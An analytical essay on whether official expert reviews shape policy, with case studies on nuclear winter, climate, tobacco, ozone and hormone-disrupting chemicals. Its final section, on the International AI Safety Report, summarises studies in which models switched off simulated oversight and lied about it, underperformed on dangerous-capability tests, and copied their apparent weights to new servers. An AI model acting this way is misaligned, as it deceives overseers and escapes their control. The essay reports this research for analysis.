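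In his 17-page reply, Weinberger quoted the committee's "clear possibility" passage in full. He also quoted its list of the largest uncertainties, from the amount of smoke to the reliability of the climate models. He then cited an interim report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force had written that current knowledge no more ruled out "no long-term climatic effects" than it ruled out months of freezing weather. Weinberger told Congress that these observations were consistent with the committee's findings.

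The warning lost most of its force between the committee's report and Weinberger's. The committee called severe effects a clear possibility unless at least one factor turned out near the mild end of its range, while the task force gave mild and severe outcomes equal weight. A reader of the committee's summary would conclude that the mid-range estimates implied serious cooling, but someone who had read only Weinberger would think that the evidence favored neither outcome. He also left out the estimate of 10 to 25°C of cooling, the advice to include the climate in any analysis of nuclear war, and the finding that a small attack on cities might do nearly as much harm as the baseline war.

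Weinberger's choice of example had the same effect. R. D. Small and B. W. Bush, who had Pentagon funding, had calculated the smoke from fires at 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. Their result was 30 times lower than the 1983 paper's comparable figure for July and almost 300 times lower for January. Weinberger used this gap to show how large the uncertainties were. But most of the smoke that matters comes from cities and industry, and Turco points out that fires in open country would be a secondary source whichever estimate was right. He adds that a later analysis raised the Small and Bush fuel estimates about tenfold. Turco was defending his own paper, but burning cities are also the main source in the committee's baseline.

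Weinberger concluded that deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, "remain fundamentally sound". He wrote that possible climatic effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the United States did so by being able to retaliate. He noted that the country had cut the total explosive yield of its stockpile by nearly a factor of four over about 20 years. More accurate weapons with smaller yields would start fewer fires, and future warheads that explode underground might start fewer still. However, he thought it was too early to design anything for this purpose, because changes such as exploding weapons closer to the ground to limit fires might produce worse fallout. The Federal Emergency Management Agency gave a similar answer about civil defense.

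All of this could be an honest response to poor data, but Weinberger's preface makes that harder to believe. He recalled earlier scares about the global effects of nuclear weapons and wrote that, in each case, the government had concluded that the basic elements of its policy would be sound even if the effect turned out to be "very widespread and very severe". If so, uncertainty was not the reason policy stayed the same, and a more confident committee would have received much the same answer.

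### A hearing and a small budget

Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on Weinberger's report on 14 March 1985. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, Sagan said he would have given the report a D in his graduate seminar, or perhaps a C minus if he was in a good mood. He complained of "grave omissions", including the effects on food production, plants, animals and society, and said the Pentagon had used the study to justify its policies instead of reexamining them. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had heard no science from Sagan, only a "shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement" that did not deserve even an F.

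They disagreed less about the science than their insults suggest. Sagan and Weinberger both accepted that smoke might block the sun and lower temperatures below freezing. Perle argued that, like it or not, an effective deterrent was the best way to ensure this never happened. Sagan wanted American and Soviet scientists to study the problem together, but Perle refused because, he said, Soviet researchers let politics influence their findings.

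The members also asked about money. The abstract of the hearing record, US House of Representatives' *Nuclear winter* (1985), mentions concern that the Defense Department had requested only $2.5 million for nuclear winter research out of a budget of nearly $40 billion. That must be its research budget, since the whole department cost several times as much. Its spending on the subject had grown from $400,000 in 1983 to $1.1 million in 1984 and $1.5 million in 1985, while the Energy Department was spending about $2 million a year.

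Congress was dissatisfied with Weinberger's report and ordered another in the same format by March 1986. It also made a nonbinding recommendation that the president propose a joint study to the Soviet Union. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, then reviewed the subject. Its report, *Nuclear Winter* (1986), found that Pentagon officials knew about nuclear winter but had neither planned nor considered any action on it. A staff officer under the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the auditors that there was no new guidance and that target planners counted only immediate blast damage, although the committee had asked in 1984, more than a year earlier, for any analysis of nuclear war to include climatic effects.

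GAO also described how the government decided what to spend on reducing the uncertainties. In 1984 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, asked for a research plan involving several agencies. Its drafters offered three options for 1986: keeping spending at $3.5 million, adding $4 million, or adding $10.5 million. The government added $2 million, for a total of $5.5 million. Observing one large fire from the air cost between $400,000 and $1 million, so the increase would have covered two to five fires and nothing else. The White House science office asked GAO to remove the funding options from its report and objected that discussing policy at all gave the theory more validity than it deserved, but GAO kept both the options and the policy discussion.

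A government that gives uncertainty as its reason for waiting should want to reduce that uncertainty, but this one chose an increase in research funding half the size of the middle option. That choice is better evidence for the deflation view than anything Weinberger wrote. More money might have narrowed the range of smoke estimates within a few years, but the committee had warned that research could not settle everything, because nobody can know in advance how many weapons a future enemy will fire, at what targets or in which season.

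GAO also described a Canadian review that gave very different advice. In January 1985 the Royal Society of Canada found nuclear winter a credible and formidable threat and recommended that the Canadian government immediately consider the military, strategic and social consequences, despite the many uncertainties. Canada had no nuclear strategy of its own to defend. Reviewers in both countries saw roughly the same gaps in the evidence, which suggests that their views on whether it was too early to think about policy did not depend on those gaps alone.

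### Better models and the end of the Cold War

Some explanations for why the warning faded don't blame the review or the Pentagon. One is that better models made the danger look smaller. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists whom the 1985 committee thanks in its acknowledgments, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the original apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely improbable. Their three-dimensional simulations, which included oceans and moving smoke, produced something more like a sudden autumn. Other groups also published milder results. Readers who had heard in 1983 that a small war could freeze the planet had reason to feel misled.

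*Climate and Smoke* (1990), by Turco, Toon and colleagues from the 1983 paper, surveyed the newer work and reported that three-dimensional models gave average midsummer cooling of 10 to 20°C in the northern mid-latitudes, with local drops of up to 35°C. The group had changed most of its inputs since 1983. Some estimates of burnable material, such as construction lumber, had fallen to a half or a third of the first figures, but the expected soot per ton of fuel had risen five- or sixfold, and the share of soot removed early had fallen. These changes largely cancelled out. The group was judging its own theory, so its findings should not settle the question, but its range falls within the one the committee gave five years earlier, which is evidence that the committee had not understated the cooling.

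Thompson and Schneider published more than a year after Weinberger told Congress that policy was sound, so milder models cannot explain his answer, though they may be why Congress did not press him much harder afterward.

In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) looked at why the government apparently lost interest in nuclear winter. They put most weight on the end of the Cold War, but also cite impractical policy proposals, trouble caused by mixing science and politics, and scientific uncertainties that were difficult to resolve. By their own count, publications peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The end of the Cold War can therefore explain why interest did not return in the 1990s, but not why it fell so early. They counted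 only full simulations and selected policy papers, so the figures are a rough guide to what officials thought.

Some officials continued to take the subject seriously in private. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, has published a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing from February 1984 that warned of "atmospheric trauma". It also has a 1988 study by several agencies that projected severe disruption of food production, processing and distribution. Reagan himself called nuclear winter theoretically possible. The review and the Pentagon's reply had made it easier to leave policy alone, but they had not persuaded these officials that the warning was false.

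Researchers returned to the question in 2007 by simulating a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. An early study found that land would cool by one to two degrees Celsius for years. In 2018 a group at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the same kind of war and found no nuclear winter effect. Several researchers behind an earlier simulation replied that Los Alamos had modeled a fire unlike those that would burn in crowded cities. According to Scouras and colleagues, the two sides mainly disagree about how much fuel a city contains and whether a firestorm would form, a mass fire that draws in wind from all sides and lifts smoke very high. A study from Lawrence Livermore then found a larger effect than Los Alamos had but a shorter one than earlier studies had, leaving the smoke calculations of 1985 still unsettled.

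Congress asked for another official review in the defense authorization act for 2021. The National Academies published it in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, and this time the review was also asked to cover ecosystems, society and the economy. It still gives no estimate of deaths, according to energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a summary on a personal blog, although other researchers have put the toll at between one and five billion. The United Nations General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up its own scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Russia, voted against it. The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027.

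### The dispute over the 1983 climate report

The 1985 committee gave a fair account, and the officials who quoted it were mostly responsible for weakening the warning. Critics of another National Research Council report from the same period blame the committee that wrote it.

In 1979 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether climate models were right about carbon dioxide. A small group under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the earth by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The group looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and did not find one. In the report's foreword, Verner Suomi warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

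Congress asked for a fuller study in the Energy Security Act of 1980. William Nierenberg, the physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee, which included economists as well as natural scientists. Its report, *Changing Climate*, appeared in October 1983, the same month as Sagan's *Parade* article. The committee kept a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but judged the lower half more likely based on the previous century's temperature record. It advised "caution, not panic", recommended more research and monitoring, and did not think the evidence justified moving away from fossil fuels.

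Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell (2008), in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, accuse Nierenberg of using the report to play down the risk. They argue that its natural scientists expected serious warming, but that the synthesis followed the economists, who stressed uncertainty about the future and people's ability to adapt or migrate. In their view, this turned a scientific finding about a danger into an economic argument for waiting. They link his handling of the report to his politics, since he later helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that defended the Strategic Defense Initiative and later disputed the evidence on global warming. Oreskes and Conway add in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the physicist Alvin Weinberg wrote a harsh review of the report.

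Nicolas Nierenberg, William's son, responded with Walter Tschinkel and Victoria Tschinkel in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (2010). After studying how the committee had worked, they concluded that the synthesis was the members' shared view and that the chairman had not imposed it. They argue that its findings matched what most experts believed in 1983, that recommending research before action was ordinary advice at the time, and that Oreskes and her colleagues judge the committee by what scientists learned later.

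A son defending his father has an obvious interest, but the reply answers the charge about motive fairly well. If the natural scientists on the committee accepted the synthesis, it is hard to say that Nierenberg misrepresented them. The reply is weaker on the charge about emphasis. Charney's group had put the middle of its range at about 3°C, and Nierenberg's committee told readers to expect less. A committee can reach such a judgment honestly and still make a danger sound less urgent than the previous panel did.

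This case also fits the deflation view poorly, because the warning that *Changing Climate* weakened was hardly popular; few Americans had heard of global warming in 1983. The main competing report was also a government document, the Environmental Protection Agency's *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, released only days earlier. It expected noticeable warming by the 1990s and said that even a ban on coal would delay it only by some years. Keyworth, who would ask for the nuclear winter research plan four months later, called the agency's report alarmist and told reporters to rely on the Academy's.

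## The view that politics decides and the review changes little

People who hold the third view think that officials usually pick the expert report they prefer, as Keyworth did with the two climate reports of 1983. Voters, lobbyists and emergencies push lawmakers toward a decision, and the lawmakers then look for a report that supports it. If so, it matters little whether the experts confirm a popular warning or play it down.

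### Streams and windows

The best-known account of how a subject gets lawmakers' attention is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, published by the political scientist John Kingdon in 1984. He described policymaking as three separate streams, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in a recent book on his framework. The problem stream holds the conditions that people think the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop and debate proposals. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. Occasionally the three meet in a brief "policy window", and a new law becomes possible.

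A crisis or an accident can open a window for a new policy, and so can policy entrepreneurs, people who promote a favorite proposal whenever they see a chance. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), lobbyists and advocates promote proposals visibly, while analysts, academics and researchers are "hidden". Sudden, rare and harmful events that expose a danger, which political scientists call focusing events, have different effects at different times and in different fields, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a survey of the research. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close before anyone has used them, because attention often moves to another problem.

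In Kingdon's scheme, the members of an official panel are "hidden participants" who can describe a problem or draft a proposal but do not control the elections and accidents that can lead lawmakers to act. Weiss's interviews with congressional staff are consistent with this view, since people who use analysis mainly for political advantage have presumably already chosen a side.

The scheme is too easy to apply in hindsight, because anyone who knows that a law passed can claim that a window was open. A fair test has to name the conditions in advance. For dangerous products and technologies, supporters of the third view can name four: an agency already has the power to act, cheap substitutes exist, the opponents of a law are weak or divided, and some event has shocked the public. If they are right, the law should be stronger when more of these conditions hold, however firm or hesitant the experts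 were.

### Cigarettes: a firm verdict and a mild label

On 11 January 1964 Surgeon General Luther Terry released a 387-page report by an advisory committee on smoking. The committee had drawn on more than 7,000 research articles, according to the medical magazine Proto (2015). Its verdict was firmer than lawmakers usually get: cigarettes were a health hazard "of sufficient importance in the United States to warrant appropriate remedial action".

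No statute, agency ruling or court decision then required a health warning on cigarettes, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, did not need a new law, and it proposed a rule on cigarette advertising that same month. After proceedings in March and June, it concluded that the advertisements misled people and that the companies had a responsibility to warn them. It wanted warnings on packs and in advertisements.

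Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965* compares the warning label the FTC first wanted with the one Congress chose. The FTC wanted the label to state that smoking "is dangerous to health" and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress removed the mention of death and cancer and changed "is dangerous" to "may be hazardous", so the label in the law read "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health".

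The FTC had softened its position slightly before Congress acted. The tobacco companies lobbied hard and ran a publicity campaign about their industry's importance to the economy. Friedman (2025) writes on the History channel's website that by June 1964 the FTC was willing to let each manufacturer write its own warning, as long as it clearly stated that smoking can lead to death from cancer and other illnesses. Congress then asked the FTC to postpone its rule, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*. Harold Cooley, a congressman from North Carolina, proposed spending $5 million on research that would "dispel all the disquiet about smoking".

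The act that Congress passed in July 1965 required the warning on cigarette packs but not in advertisements. For four years, it also barred the states and federal regulators from setting stricter rules. The House had wanted to permanently bar the FTC from requiring health warnings in advertisements. According to an archive exhibit at the University of Delaware, Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, urged President Johnson to veto the bill if that provision stayed in. Health groups denounced the act as too weak.

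This looks like good evidence that politics decides, and that a firmer report could hardly have helped. An agency was able to act, but smokers had no cheap substitute, and the industry was rich, united and well represented in Congress. The law was a disclosure rule, the third step on the four-step scale, and was partly meant to restrain the agency that had taken the experts most seriously.

The FTC's history is harder to explain on this view. Between 1945 and 1960 it completed seven cases against cigarette companies over medical or health claims, including one about whether Kool cigarettes protected smokers from colds. It had the power to act against the industry throughout, but it did not try to make every company warn its customers until January 1964. The industry, the smokers and the FTC's powers were much the same that month as in December. The committee's report is the obvious explanation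 for the timing, even if lobbying explains why the law was so mild.

Congress returned to cigarettes when the four years were nearly over. The House commerce committee held 13 days of hearings in April 1969, according to a chronology by the Congressional Research Service (1979), and President Nixon signed a second act on 1 April 1970. It banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. By then federal regulators were requiring stations that ran cigarette commercials to carry a significant amount of anti-smoking messages too, so the companies' commercials helped put those messages on the air. The second act also changed the label to say that the Surgeon General had determined that cigarettes were dangerous, six years after the experts had reached that verdict.

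### The ozone layer: estimates that moved the wrong way

The ozone layer, which begins about 12 kilometers up, absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun that would harm people and other living things. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, asked what happened to the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators. These gases don't break down in the lower air. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they drift up into the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy as many as 10,000 ozone molecules.

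The National Research Council published two reports in 1976 on the danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer. In August 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act. The amendments required the EPA and other agencies to study the ozone layer and report to Congress every two years, and they gave the EPA power to regulate substances that threatened the layer. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in most spray cans.

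The order of these events fits the certification view well, but so do the four conditions. Makers of deodorant and hairspray could switch to other propellants or to pumps, and few voters would miss the old cans. The spray-can ban came after 1974, the year of Molina and Rowland's hypothesis. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk that Albritton, an atmospheric scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, gave soon after the 1987 ozone treaty, mistakenly puts the ban in 1974, which would place it before any official review.

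After 1977, the law led to reviews as well as resulting from them. The EPA had to report to Congress by January 1982, so it commissioned the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) to help with that report. Lawmakers thus received a series of four official estimates of how much ozone CFCs would eventually destroy, and the estimates swung widely. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), in *Physics Today*, reports the first two, and a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) gives the other two.

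| Report | Estimated loss of ozone | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | Clean Air Act amendments, then the American ban on most CFC sprays |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years | No new American limits on CFCs |
| March 1982 | 5 to 9% | No new American limits on CFCs |
| February 1984 | 2 to 4% | The Vienna Convention of March 1985, on research and sharing data, with no limits on CFCs |

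The official estimate more than doubled in 1979, but Congress and the EPA set no new limits in response. A British government report published around that time argued that scientists understood too little for such figures to mean much. The 1984 estimate was between an eighth and a quarter of the 1979 one, yet the strongest agreement came three and a half years later. If the size of the official estimate had driven policy, the strongest action would have followed the 1979 estimate rather than the 1984 one.

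A British team led by Joe Farman measured a 40 percent loss of ozone over Antarctica in the southern spring of 1984 and published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985. No model had predicted anything like it, and the team at first suspected its instruments were faulty. In August 1985 a NASA scientist showed satellite pictures that confirmed the hole. As the US government's Climate Change Science Program (2008) later put it, ozone loss had until then been a prediction about the future, and now it was happening.

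The other conditions changed soon afterward. In June 1986 CFC manufacturers suggested they might be able to make safe substitutes if the price was high enough. That September a major industry lobbying group said it would support limits on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont said it would call for limits on world production. In December the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent over the next decade, but under pressure from some senior officials it lowered this to 50 percent the following April. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels in 1990 and to cut emissions to 80 percent of those levels in 1994 and 50 percent in 1999.

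All four conditions held by then, and the result was the strongest measure in this section. The ozone hole may not explain this result, however. According to Albritton, who knew the scientific advice at first hand, nobody offered the hole to the negotiators as a reason for the treaty, because scientists had not yet agreed on what caused it. They also disagreed about the measurements from the rest of the world. Some thought that satellites and ground stations showed ozone falling in roughly the pattern the theory predicted, while others attributed the apparent decline to drifting sensors and dust from the El Chichón volcano.

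Albritton thinks the real foundation was an assessment that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and NASA published in 1986, which summarized the work of about 200 scientists. The advice to the negotiators rested on models of the next 75 years. In these models, the world would lose about 10 percent of its ozone if CFC emissions kept growing by 3 percent a year, or about ninefold in total. If governments froze emissions, the average loss would stay at 2 percent or less. That average made a freeze sound sufficient, but even with a freeze, the models showed losses of 4 percent at 40 degrees north, the latitude of Philadelphia and Madrid, and up to 7 percent at 60 degrees north.

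A freeze was not enough because CFCs stay in the air for about a century. Only about 1 percent of the gas breaks down each year, so with constant yearly releases the amount in the air keeps growing until it reaches about a hundred years' worth. The scientists therefore told the negotiators that a substantial reduction was needed to keep ozone losses in the north within natural variation.

Albritton's account may overstate the influence of the science, because a scientist who advised on a treaty will tend to think the advice mattered. Diplomats also write down the reasons they can all agree on, which may not be the reasons that moved them. Everyone at Montreal had been reading about the ozone hole for two years, and that may have influenced them too. Still, the treaty follows the scientists' argument that a freeze alone would fail in the north, so it begins with a freeze and then requires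 cuts. The last cut, 50 percent, matches the position the Americans took after retreating from 95 percent. Governments went beyond a freeze because of the models, but they settled on 50 percent through bargaining.

### Hormone-disrupting chemicals: a law before the verdict

Some synthetic chemicals imitate or block the body's hormones, especially the female hormone estrogen. The popular warning about them was *Our Stolen Future*, a 1996 book by Theo Colborn, Dianne Dumanoski and John Peterson Myers, which linked such chemicals to deformed and declining wildlife, falling human fertility and several cancers. *Environmental Exposure to Endocrine Disruptors* (Schierow and Buck, 2002), a report for Congress, traces lawmakers' interest to a House hearing in October 1993, where some of the researchers whose findings later appeared in the book testified.

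The Senate acted before the book was published. In the Congress of 1993–94 it unanimously adopted an amendment by Alfonse D'Amato and Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York that would have told the EPA to screen pesticides and other chemicals for estrogen-like effects. The bill died, and in November 1995 the senators offered an identical amendment to a new drinking water bill. D'Amato explained in a speech printed in the Congressional Record that the women of Long Island suspected their high breast cancer rates came from pesticides that farmers had once spread on potato fields. He also cited a study by Mary Wolff of Mount Sinai, who compared the blood of 58 women with breast cancer and 171 women without it. The women with cancer had 35 percent more DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, and women with the most DDE were four times as likely to have the disease as women with the least. D'Amato told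 the Senate that the government could not wait for "a smoking gun".

Moynihan stressed that the amendment asked for little. A chemical that tested positive would not automatically face regulation, because screening only identifies possible hazards and helps the EPA set priorities. But *Bill has EPA policing plastics*, in the trade magazine Packaging World, described an "eleventh-hour amendment" that its opponents hoped to soften, and reported that the EPA considered an all-encompassing program unrealistic.

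Congress put the screening program into two laws in August 1996, the Food Quality Protection Act and amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act. The EPA had two years to develop the program and three to put it into effect. Congress was also among those that had asked the National Research Council to study the whole question. The study took four years, according to *Cause for Precautionary Action* (1999) in the environmentalist newsletter Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly, so the panel must already have been at work when Congress passed the laws without waiting for its findings.

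The National Research Council announced the findings of *Hormonally Active Agents in the Environment* on 3 August 1999, three years to the day after the Food Quality Protection Act became law. The panel agreed that high doses of these chemicals can harm people and animals, and judged that they had probably contributed to the decline of some wildlife, including Great Lakes birds and the alligators of Lake Apopka in Florida. It could say little about the low doses that most people encounter. It was more definite about breast cancer, finding that the available studies did not support a link with adult exposure to DDT, DDE or PCBs, the chemicals in Wolff's study. The main argument in D'Amato's speech had not held up, although the panel noted that nobody had studied whether exposure before birth led to cancer later.

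The sixteen members acknowledged in their summary that they had disagreed. Some gave more weight than others to animal experiments or to evidence on related chemicals. The panel included Ana Soto of Tufts University, whose laboratory test D'Amato had recommended to the Senate by name. In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Endocrine Disrupter Hypothesis*, panel member John Stegeman explains that the panel wrote "hormonally active agents" because the usual term, "endocrine disrupter", assumes the effect is harmful. The Council's charge excluded any evaluation of policy options.

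This case is the clearest evidence for the politics view, because the review came three years after Congress passed the law and so could not have caused it. But the four conditions do not explain the law very well either. The EPA could already regulate pesticides, but no single event had shocked the country, and substitutes hardly mattered because the law took nothing off the market. A better explanation is that frightened constituents had senators who were determined to act, and that the amendment was modest enough to be included in two larger bills. Lawmakers may not need an expert verdict before passing a law that asks only for information.

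### Firm verdicts and strong laws

If lawmakers let experts decide, firmer verdicts should lead to stronger laws. The table compares the verdicts with the laws. The spray-can ban and the ozone treaty have separate rows because different reviews came before them. The last column uses the four-step scale, in which the fourth step is restrictions.

| Danger | The official verdict | The law or treaty | Step |
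|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Firm: a hazard that called for remedial action (1964) | Mild warning on packs only (1965) | 3 |
| CFCs in spray cans | Moderate: models predicted an eventual ozone loss of 7.5% (1976) | Ban on most uses (1978) | 4 |
| All CFCs | Firm about the models, divided about the measurements (1986) | Cuts to half of 1986 levels by 1999 (1987) | 4 |
| Hormone-disrupting chemicals | Uncertain: harm at high doses, little known at low ones (1999) | Screening program, ordered before the verdict (1996) | 2 to 3 |

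The firmest verdict, on cigarettes, led to a label, while a model forecast of a loss that nobody had yet measured led to a ban on a spray-can propellant. The four conditions match the last column better than the verdicts do, mostly because of the difference between these two cases. Banning a propellant that a manufacturer can replace is much easier than banning a habit that whole states depend on for income.

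Four rows cannot prove much, and the judgments in them are rough. The steps also measure only the kind of law, not how much it burdens anyone. A ban on CFC hairspray may have been easier on the industry than an honest warning about lung cancer would have been on tobacco companies.

### Timing and wording

People who think reviews matter can accept most of this and still argue that, while politics may determine whether a law passes, reviews often affect when lawmakers act and what they write. They can draw on Kingdon's own followers. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, attention moves on so quickly that specialists may have to prepare solutions before anyone wants them, as a panel does when it publishes recommendations. *Who Is a Stream* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) also gives communities of experts their own place in the framework.

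The smoking report fits this reply on timing, since the FTC proposed its rule within weeks of the report. Ozone fits it on both counts. Governments also kept using expert reviews after the Montreal Protocol. WMO (1998) was the fifth assessment that scientists had prepared as direct input to the treaty process, so negotiators had a recent summary of the science whenever they met to revise the cuts.

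Some support for this view comes from the hormone case, where Congress wrote the law without a review. The statute required the EPA to use "appropriate validated test systems", and D'Amato had assured the Senate that quick, cheap tests existed. But in 1999 the panel reported that no generally accepted, validated methods existed for screening these chemicals, and it recommended developing a battery of short-term tests. The EPA's advisory committee had estimated that the agency would need to consider about 86,000 chemicals and mixtures. In August 2000 the EPA expected to start requiring tests of some pesticides in 2003. Schierow and Buck found that the program was still not operating in February 2002, two and a half years after the legal deadline.

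A panel that reported before the vote could have told Congress that the tests were not ready. Lawmakers might then have paid for the methods first or set a later deadline. The EPA might have moved slowly anyway, so the delay only suggests that a law can suffer when lawmakers have not heard from the experts. In the pesticide law of 1964, by contrast, a change that Kennedy's panel had requested helped a court force the government to act on DDT seven years later, so supporters of the politics view would be wrong to treat a law's wording as a minor matter.

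Historians could get better evidence for deciding between the two claims by comparing drafts of a bill from before and after a review came out. The New York senators offered an identical amendment in two successive Congresses, and no panel reported in between. If bills usually change just as little when a panel does report, reviews have little effect on wording. If drafts tend to move toward the panel's findings, including those the sponsors did not welcome, the reply is right.

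Lawmakers' response to an unwelcome review also helps test this view. The 1999 panel undercut the breast cancer argument, but the screening requirement was still in force in 2002. That suggests lawmakers did not care much what the panel thought, although Congress rarely repeals a program just because its original justification has weakened. A few dozen such cases would be more informative, especially any in which lawmakers dropped a popular bill after experts doubted the danger.

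The politics view treats divisions among opponents as a cause that has nothing to do with experts, and its best example is DuPont's change of position in September 1986. That change came sixteen months after the discovery of the ozone hole, but also in the same year as the assessment by the 200 scientists. If the company's executives changed their minds because of the hole, or because they expected to sell the substitutes, the example supports the politics view. If the models in the assessment persuaded them, the review helped create one of the political conditions that supposedly made it unnecessary. The published dates fit either explanation, so the answer would have to come from the company's private papers, which may be the most important evidence as well as the hardest to get.

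## The International AI Safety Report and the warning about superintelligence

Historians can at least ask for DuPont's papers now that the ozone case is over, but the argument about advanced AI is still going on, and its main events came within two years of each other. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report and the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had already come out when AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's systems between May and July 2026. A lawmaker who called for new rules that autumn could have been responding to the book, the report or the break-in.

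Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they argue that companies grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can decide what goals a system will end up with. They expect that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will pursue goals that have no place for people, and people will be unable to stop it. They therefore ask governments for an international ban, with monitoring of the specialized chips that training requires, and they accept that states might have to enforce the ban with military force.

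The book makes a claim about the world and a political demand. The International AI Safety Report could confirm or dispute the claim, but its rules kept it from endorsing or rejecting the demand.

### From Bletchley to the second edition

The governments that met at Bletchley had already put control of AI on the experts' agenda. According to Bengio and colleagues, the governments' declaration listed problems of control among the risks of frontier AI, along with misuse and cybersecurity.

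Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honors, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including two dozen senior advisers who commented on the draft. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

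The report's advisers disagreed before they started. Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell have both warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, another adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, argue that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. A report they all helped prepare was unlikely to call extinction either certain or impossible.

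The first edition, from January 2025, was similar in size, with 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organizations, according to Ali (2025) in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. It described three expert views on loss of control, according to *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a Guardian article reposted by e-mc2.gr. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. Bengio told the Guardian that agents could not yet do the long-term planning that such scenarios require.

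AI capabilities then changed so quickly that the team issued two interim updates before publishing the second edition on 3 February 2026. That edition draws on research published before December 2025. By then, Bengio and colleagues write, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

### The findings on loss of control

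Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They exclude everyday failures, such as a chatbot threatening its user, and set aside the slower possibility that people hand over so many decisions to machines that nobody is really in charge.

Three conditions would have to hold for AI systems to undermine human control. The systems would need the capabilities to do it and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy them somewhere that gave them the opportunity. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities whatever its abilities, while a system that can rent cloud computers could try to copy itself onto them.

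The International AI Safety Report treats several laboratory results as established. Some models that were told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied files to new servers after researchers presented the files as its own code and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

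The International AI Safety Report also explains, with fair confidence, how such behavior can arise. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but did not make the answers correct more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved it, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin.

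The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to open a cloud computing account. Models that tried to deceive researchers usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

Experts disagree about nearly everything about the future of AI. Bengio and colleagues trace this to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some experts think human extinction is plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the capabilities to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

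The three conditions help explain why experts' estimates differ so widely. All three must hold, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities of each, assuming the earlier conditions hold. Someone who puts each at 90 percent gets about 73 percent overall, while someone who puts each at 20 percent gets 0.8 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, since the International AI Safety Report gives no probabilities for loss of control, but they show how differences on each condition multiply into a roughly ninety-fold difference in the result. Yudkowsky and Soares regard all three as close to certain once someone builds superintelligence.

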